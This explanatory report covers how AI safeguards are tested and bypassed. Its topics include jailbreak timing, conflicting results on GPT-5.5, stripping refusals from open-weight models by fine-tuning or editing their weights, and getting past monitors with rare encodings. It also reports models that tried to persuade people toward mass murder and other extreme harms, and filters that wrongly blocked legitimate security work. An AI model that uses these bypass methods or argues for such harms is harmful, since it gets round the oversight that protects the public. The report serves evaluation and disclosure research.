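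Safeguards can differ between customers on the same day. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with some of these safeguards relaxed, to people and organisations it has vetted. At release, life scientists could apply through a verification programme, and Anthropic planned to relax the cyber safeguards through a similar programme soon after.

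Mythos 5.1 also runs inside Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws and suggests repairs. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it, although most cannot use Mythos 5.1 directly. A company might therefore send Fable 5.1 a question about a software flaw and have it blocked, while Claude Security uses the same weights to scan the company's code for flaws.

The two names are useful to testers because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so any difference between their results must come from something else. If Mythos 5.1 completes a cyber task that Fable 5.1 does not, the safeguards are the most likely reason. However, the name "Mythos 5.1" is ambiguous. Anthropic says the model has more permissive safeguards when explaining who can use it, but "no safeguards" when explaining its evaluations. Some published results may therefore describe a configuration that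 even vetted customers do not get. Anthropic does state whether each test used Fable or Mythos, which many reports on AI models do not do for comparable configurations.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the previous model, Claude Fable 5, automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who sent such a request to Fable 5 might therefore have graded an answer from Opus 4.8. In FAR.AI's July tests, by contrast, the API blocked harmful requests to Fable 5 without returning an answer from either model. The treatment of a flagged request may thus depend on its content, the channel or the date.

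Anthropic reports that its filters block fewer harmless requests in Fable 5.1 than they did in Fable 5 at launch. Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. The filters still block some legitimate work because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it tries to make them more accurate. A security company that rejected Fable 5 in June because of unnecessary refusals would have to test Fable 5.1 before rejecting it too.

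OpenAI's model names raise a similar problem. GPT-5.5 Instant is a different product from GPT-5.5, which the company also calls GPT-5.5 Thinking. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that OpenAI treats as highly capable in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, with corresponding safeguards. The previous Instant model, GPT-5.3 Instant, presumably lacked some of these safeguards, so a jailbreak that worked on it might fail on GPT-5.5 Instant for that reason alone.

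### Numerical precision and the copy being served

Open weights avoid some of these problems because the developer cannot alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. But two people may still run the same open-weight model differently. One common difference is numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values and an 8-bit number at most 256, so lower precision introduces rounding errors. These are usually small, but they can change the model's next word when two options are almost equally likely, and whether the model refuses sometimes depends on the first few words of its response.

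CAISI chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 to match Z.ai's service, relying on a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. It checked its installation by reproducing published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

This check can detect a serious fault but not a slight loss of ability. CAISI measured a score of 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, with a standard error of 2.0 points, so random variation could move the result by about four points in either direction and could hide a small effect of reduced precision. The check also does not show whether the 8-bit version refuses as often as the 16-bit version. Testing that requires running the same harmful requests at both precisions.

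The wording of the prompt affected scores even when the weights and precision were fixed. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how to format the answer. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower, so a tester who left it out could easily conclude that Z.ai had exaggerated its results. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in system prompts, token limits and the software that lets the model use tools.

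Outsiders can check the numerical precision of a model they run themselves, but for a hosted model they generally have to rely on the hosting company's word. A closed model's developer could change the precision without telling customers or changing the model's name.

### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and over 7 hours in the other. Davies gives the same times in his talk, along with figures for different types of request and different developers.

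| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| The same model, tested on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Because the time needed to jailbreak a model depends on the type of request, the same model could appear 30 times as hard to jailbreak in a report that tests biology as in one that tests fraud. Davies thinks this helps explain why a model can look very secure in its developer's system card while people on social media post harmful answers from it within days. Developers build their strongest safeguards for a narrow set of dangerous subjects, and people on social media often try others.

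The institute does not name the two systems, so the 40-fold difference cannot be taken as one developer's progress. The times also depend on what the attackers already know. The expert broke the weaker system with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the stronger system. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and adds that attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve. If the testers were more skilled by the later test, the comparison may understate the improvement.

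More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' GPQA scores with the success rates of attacks collected in a public competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), and differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The table gives times instead of success rates, but the institute concludes from both measures that a company's investment in safeguards matters much more than its model's general ability.

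A model's greater ability can even help an attacker. If the model can read a rare language or encoding that its monitoring model cannot, an attacker can use that language or encoding to get harmful answers past the monitor. A company that upgrades its main model but keeps an old monitor could make its service easier to jailbreak.

The institute found that open-weight models took far less time to jailbreak than the best-defended closed models, but about as long as closed models with weaker defences. This fits the wide spread among closed models on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

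### Two reports on GPT-5.5

AISI and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 a few months apart, and their results appear to conflict on whether the model has a universal jailbreak. The table shows how the tests differed. The details of AISI's work come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
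|---|---|---|
| Date of testing | Before the model's release in April 2026 | Week of 29 June 2026 |
| Safeguards | A version that OpenAI later updated | Those on the API that week |
| Attacks | Developed by experts over six hours | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance |
| Harmful requests | Cyber requests supplied by OpenAI | 72 requests in each of five domains |
| Type of use | Included multi-turn agent tasks | Chat only |
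| Result | A jailbreak that worked on every request | No attack that worked on 75% of a domain's requests |

The different results don't necessarily mean that either tester made a mistake. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness between April and June, but AISI's jailbreak might still have worked in June and not been in FAR.AI's fixed sample. FAR.AI's attacks might also have failed against the safeguards that AISI broke, in which case OpenAI's updates would have made no difference to FAR.AI's result.

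Two more tests would help separate these explanations. Trying AISI's jailbreak on the June service would show whether the updates had stopped it. Running FAR.AI's attacks against the pre-release safeguards would show whether that sample could have detected the earlier weakness. Outsiders cannot run the second test without OpenAI's help, because the company has replaced those safeguards. With an open-weight model, anyone who kept the original files could repeat an old test years later.

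Both reports need to give the information in every row of the table for their results to be comparable. They need to give the date of testing, since a report may appear months later. "GPT-5.5 with safeguards" is not specific enough if OpenAI changed the safeguards during the test, so the testers should record each change they know about and say which results came before it. They also need to describe the attacks, the requests and how they judged success, or readers may conclude that a model is weaker when it only faced a harder test.

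Testers should also report the reasoning setting, as Grok 4.1 Fast shows. Claude shows why they should state the system prompt, the customer's level of access and, where they can find out, which model actually answered. For downloaded weights, they should add the numerical precision and the software settings. If testers cannot establish one of these details, saying so still helps the reader. According to Digital Watch, for example, AISI disclosed that a configuration issue had kept it from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

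## Open weights after their safeguards are removed

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can repeat an old test on it, but can also change the model. If the pupil had the homework tutor's weights on her own computer, she could train it to give her solutions instead of having to trick it.

Besides prompting an open-weight model, an attacker can retrain it, edit its weights directly and run it without any external filters, and will choose whatever works best. An attack success rate measured with prompts is therefore a lower bound on how far people can misuse the model.

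CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports on a test by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make and scored how consistently each model refused. Open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. As released, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, but a copy with its trained refusals removed scored about 3.

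Attackers can download models that others have already modified. In late September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used such models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Its benchmark measures only whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer.

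### Knowledge without refusals

A modified model that complies with every request is dangerous only if it also has useful knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI study, measured compliance and knowledge separately in Meta's Llama-3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

For compliance, they used open-ended dangerous requests, including 283 about biological weapons. For knowledge, they used harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. They then multiplied the two results:

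effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy on knowledge questions

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The table uses these figures to illustrate the effect of size, assuming both models went from 5% to 95% compliance.

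| Model | Accuracy | Capability with refusals | Capability without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The two models look almost equally harmless with refusals intact, but the larger one is clearly more dangerous once refusals are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference in a model's danger before and after removing refusals the "safety gap", and found that it grew with model size in both model families.

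The knowledge score is a rough measure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the same biology questions. A model that scores 55% may therefore know very little biology, and the real difference in knowledge between small and large models is probably greater than the difference in their scores. The formula could also overstate the danger, because a model may be less accurate on dangerous requests than on harmless questions.

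Removing refusals by fine-tuning reduced the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing them by editing the weights directly caused no noticeable loss, so developers cannot count on the removal of refusals to make a model useless.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It searched through 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method to find the most harmful result an attacker could get. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they were compliant, specific and convincing.

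The researchers counted a modified model only if it lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this rule, the search can favour models that agree to every request but have lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test when they maximised harmfulness alone.

Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. They averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious methods, so the result does not depend on one unusually effective method.

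After tampering, the differences between the models' scores are too small to be a good reason for choosing one model over another. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterwards. Meta trains its Llama models extensively to refuse harmful requests, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 after tampering.

Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model 0.93, so size alone does not seem to protect a model. Steph Guerra, who studies AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, reports a similar finding for more capable models in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), where she calls removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost".

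Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that merging or compressing models can have the same effect without reducing their performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should therefore repeat the safety tests, because the published results are for the original weights.

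### OpenAI's attack on its own model

An attacker with enough money can also train a model to be better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

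Researchers first trained a near-final version of the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, on 264 hacking puzzles.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals so that they were comparing the models' abilities.

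The released gpt-oss scored zero on free-response questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It remained below the expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

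The cyber training made little difference. The original model never refused a task in these tests, so removing refusals could not improve its score. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the five simulated networks.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it was deciding whether to release the model. But the researchers did not give rival open-weight models the same training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. However, their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model.

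Few developers publish tests of this kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices that the paper proposes, and most met none.

### How far open models are behind

Once refusals are easy to remove, the most useful comparison is between models' capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two open-weight models with closed models of similar ability and counted the months between their releases.

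| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attacks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

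AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind in the network attacks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. However, the new estimate depends on only two models, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

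Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra attempts would help only if the model sometimes succeeded.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a stronger open model, that same month. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table also includes ExploitBench results reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

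| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score | Exploits that ran the attacker's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best US models | 28.5 | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. If it were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried seven times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once:

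1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

On a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attack. The result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access, but not that it could break into a well-run company.

The US models were run without their system-level safeguards, and most people cannot use them in that form. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without filters, so an estimate of the risk added by its release should also compare it with GLM-5.2, which was already available for download. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

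The Decoder suggests that closed models' filters may have contributed to Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, those outputs would contain little material on such tasks. This would explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on cyber tests, but the accusation is unproven.

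In December 2026, AISI reported that two newer closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

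If a lag of 4 to 7 months still applied, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large gains closed models have made since April 2026.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge needed to answer them. Developers can instead filter its training data to try to prevent it from learning dangerous material.

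In the *Deep Ignorance* study, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained several terms associated with biological threats. The resulting models showed much less knowledge of these threats than an unfiltered model but did about as well on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards generally failed within a few hundred. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with millions of dollars to spend, could train for much longer.

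Filtering also failed to stop models from using the missing information when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. This may help an attacker only a little, because someone who has found the right passage can also read it. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented the models from using the supplied text. No defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

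OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. For gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the filtering, possibly because a model can still learn a subject from half the material.

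The other main approach, tamper-resistant training, is meant to make safeguards harder to remove after the model has learned dangerous material. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models and found none that withstood a full-strength attack while preserving the model's usefulness. A published model with a defence called TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but its accuracy on the general knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% without the defence, so much of its apparent safety may come from a loss of ability.

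Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. With a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Against the strong attack, scores remained at 0.82 or higher. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them more laborious. The results so far support this view, and current defences add little work for a capable attacker.

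### Changing a closed model

Closed models can also lose their safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers offer. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that hide harmful training material among ordinary examples or disguise it to evade the developer's checks.

Sirisha Rambhatla, a TamperBench researcher, acknowledges in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Guerra says closed models are "not tamper-free either".

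The developer of a closed model still has more ways to limit the damage. It can inspect the training examples, restrict the amount of training, repair the fine-tuned copy afterwards and keep filters running around it. A defence that works only against weak attacks may therefore be useful in a fine-tuning service, even though someone with the weights could defeat it by training for longer. TamperBench tested only open-weight models, so it does not show how much harder the same attacks would be through such a service.

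### The dispute over release

Because modification is hard to prevent, some safety researchers argue that developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. In The Next Web's report on GLM-5.2, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its systems.

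Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that his company turned to GLM-5.2 after an attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards of closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged its analysis of the attack as an attempted exploit. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

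Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that filters can obstruct legitimate defence, but weaker evidence that everyone needs access to the weights, since a developer could give vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. However, a company would need to be vetted before an attack began, and it might not want to send details of a breach to another company. With an open-weight model, it can start work at once on its own machines.

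AISI's estimate of the lag supports Papadatos's concern about speed. By that estimate, defenders have a few months to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards, and only those with access to the best closed models can make full use of that time. Many hospitals would need longer than that to replace old software.

The balance may be different in biology. Guerra describes getting information from a model as a small step towards an attack, because the attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release a biological agent. Governments and companies can intervene at these later stages, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But the defensive case for releasing model weights is probably weaker too, because people responding to an outbreak seldom need instructions for causing one.

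Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

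Nobody had independently verified these results when Moonshot announced them, and the reported comparison does not show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning. Losing that ability may also make the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations find flaws in their own software, and its cyber test measured the ability to find flaws as well as exploit them.

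## How developers respond to reported weaknesses

Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro did not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. When someone reports a weakness, any developer of open-weight models can protect its own service and improve the next release, but it cannot change copies that people already have.

### From private report to publication

Suppose a teacher discovers that the homework tutor gives full solutions to anyone who claims to work at the school. Under coordinated disclosure, she first reports this privately to the company, with the conversations and their dates. The company tries to reproduce the problem, which may take several attempts because the tutor does not always give the same answer. The company then fixes the problem or declines to, perhaps because it considers the harm small or the behaviour intended. If there is a fix, someone repeats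 the attack to check it. The teacher then publishes her findings, with or without the exact wording of the attack.

Developers can fix a reported weakness within a few days. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity told OpenAI on 4 June 2026 about a weakness called AgentForger. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the weakness on 8 June.

Developers don't always announce a fix when they make it. In 2025, the security company Radware found that attackers could hijack Deep Research, an online research agent in ChatGPT. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025), people who had linked their Gmail accounts to the service may have unknowingly exposed their data. The CyberWire reports that OpenAI silently fixed the flaw in August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Between those dates, an outsider could easily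 have concluded that OpenAI was ignoring the problem.

The data would have left directly from OpenAI's servers, where a customer's own security software could not detect it. Customers therefore depended on OpenAI for a fix, but they got it without doing anything. Someone who runs downloaded weights has to find out about a weakness and deal with it themselves.

| Step | Model hosted by its developer | Weights that people have downloaded |
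|---|---|---|
| Private report | The developer can act before attackers learn of the weakness | The developer does not know everyone who has a copy |
| Reproduction | The service may have changed since the tester used it | The original files are still the same |
| Fix | A change to the model, filters or account rules protects all users | Users must install a new version or add their own filters |
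| Retest | The tester needs access to the updated service | Anyone can compare the old and new versions |
| Publication | The published attack may no longer work | The attack still works on old copies |

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. When someone reports an attack, the developer can search its records for earlier uses of that attack and close the accounts involved. A developer has no such records for copies of a model that run on other people's computers.

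### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of one disclosure. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the version OpenAI released in July 2025. It found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

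CAISI at first thought that other protections in the product made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The fix may have been fast partly because of the type of weakness. The attack needed both the ordinary software flaws and the hijacking, so closing the software flaws would have stopped it even if attackers could still hijack the agent in other ways. OpenAI does not explain which part it changed or report a success rate for the attack after the fix. The case is good evidence that OpenAI responds quickly to a serious report, but it does little to show that ChatGPT Agent became much harder to hijack.

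*CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies. It refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details and does not measure the improvements separately.

From May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI to test its protections against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute repeatedly attacked the protections, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The teams met roughly once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports.

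In response to these reports, OpenAI altered parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. It also closed off ways the institute had found to input or extract harmful material without triggering moderation in some product configurations. It tested its monitoring system against universal jailbreaks that the institute had discovered by hand and with automated searches.

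Towards the end of testing, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and it argues that a real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing. OpenAI also reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. Jailbreaks had become harder to develop and more likely to be detected, but they were still possible. This fits the institute's wider finding that it could eventually break the safeguards of every system it tested.

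Anthropic also worked with both institutes over a longer period. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave them access to its systems at various stages of development. CyberScoop reports that when government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching only that attack. Restructuring is more likely to stop related attacks, but only tests with other attacks could confirm that it did.

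### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4

FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. FAR.AI's testers still got past all the safeguards that operate in real time, and OpenAI reduced the weaknesses before releasing GPT-5. FAR.AI also found critical weaknesses in Claude Opus 4's safeguards and worked with Anthropic to reduce them.

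FAR.AI held back most details of its GPT-5 tests until the end of a disclosure period. This gave OpenAI time to make further changes, but readers could not judge how general the fix was. Its newsletter gives no success rate before or after the changes. FAR.AI also asks for donations in the newsletter, so it had a reason to present its findings as useful to developers.

Still, the testers did state that they had fully bypassed the safeguards and that OpenAI had responded before release. Readers need both facts to understand that the first version's safeguards failed completely and that the released GPT-5 had stronger ones.

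### Persuasion for extreme harms

A disclosure about persuasion is better documented, because FAR.AI tested the developers' later models and published the results. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models, including two open-weight ones, would try to persuade people to accept harmful beliefs or commit crimes. The tests used 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder.

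In each test, the researchers instructed the AI model under test to argue for a statement in a conversation with a second model. The second model played a sceptical user whose belief in the statement started between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model judged whether each message attempted persuasion. The researchers did not measure whether the arguments worked, partly because it would be unethical to try to persuade real people to commit such acts.

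One hundred of the statements called for extreme harms, divided equally among physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o argued for 59 of these statements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion for about 30% of them. GPT-4o refused all 100 when the testers asked for direct help with the same acts, so a developer that tested only requests for direct help would have missed the problem.

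The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 84% of a sample of messages, and on 77% of those about extreme harms, though the researchers had selected the sample to include many hard cases. When five different judges scored the same GPT-4o conversations, GPT-4o's rate for extreme harms ranged from 56% to 65%. Differences of a few points between models may therefore mean little, but judging errors of this size cannot explain a change of 50 points.

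FAR.AI shared an early version of the work with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had tested two preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March and May 2025, and the May version argued for extreme harms very often. In August, FAR.AI tested the full release, dated 17 June, and found that the rate was about 50 percentage points lower for both physical violence and sexual assault of minors. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's new GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 almost never tried to argue for extreme harms.

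FAR.AI credits its disclosure with part of Google's improvement. This is plausible, since Google had seen the results and they violated its own policies. But Gemini's rate had also changed considerably between the two preview versions. Unless Google changed the filters later, it would have had at most six weeks between the May and June releases to receive the report and retrain the model. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google started work on a solution "for future models", which suggests that some of the improvement in the June version may have had other causes.

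Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, did much worse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February 2026 and found that the model complied with almost every request. The compliance rates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 remained below 10%.

| Model | Attempts to persuade on extreme topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
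| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | about 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | below 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | below 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro showed near-total compliance at one reasoning setting, but with high reasoning its rate was below the 35% that the researchers give for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini therefore got worse at the first setting, but it is doubtful that it did with high reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had compliance rates close to zero at every reasoning level.

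The wording of the instruction mattered less. The original test described the conversation as research and told the model to argue as if its life depended on it. When the testers removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion in 75% of the extreme cases. In its safety report, Google also found that the model was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier versions. Google saw no evidence that it was better at manipulation, but Kowal and colleagues point out that the margins of error were too wide to rule this out.

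FAR.AI found no consistent trend across a year of Gemini releases. Gemini 3 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, although Flash had been the less cautious model in the previous generation. One good result after a disclosure therefore didn't reliably predict how Google's later models would do. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their rates low in the next models FAR.AI tested, which is stronger evidence of a lasting change, whether or not the disclosure caused it.

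### An old bypass in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Developers can also fail to fix a weakness that is already public. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they sent directly. But a jailbreak developed for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media worked on all the requests without modification. Two other attacks each succeeded on 99.6% of them. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism.

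DeepSeek could have found the bypass online before it released V4-Pro, so a private report was hardly necessary. The company either did not train the model to resist the attack or tried to and failed.

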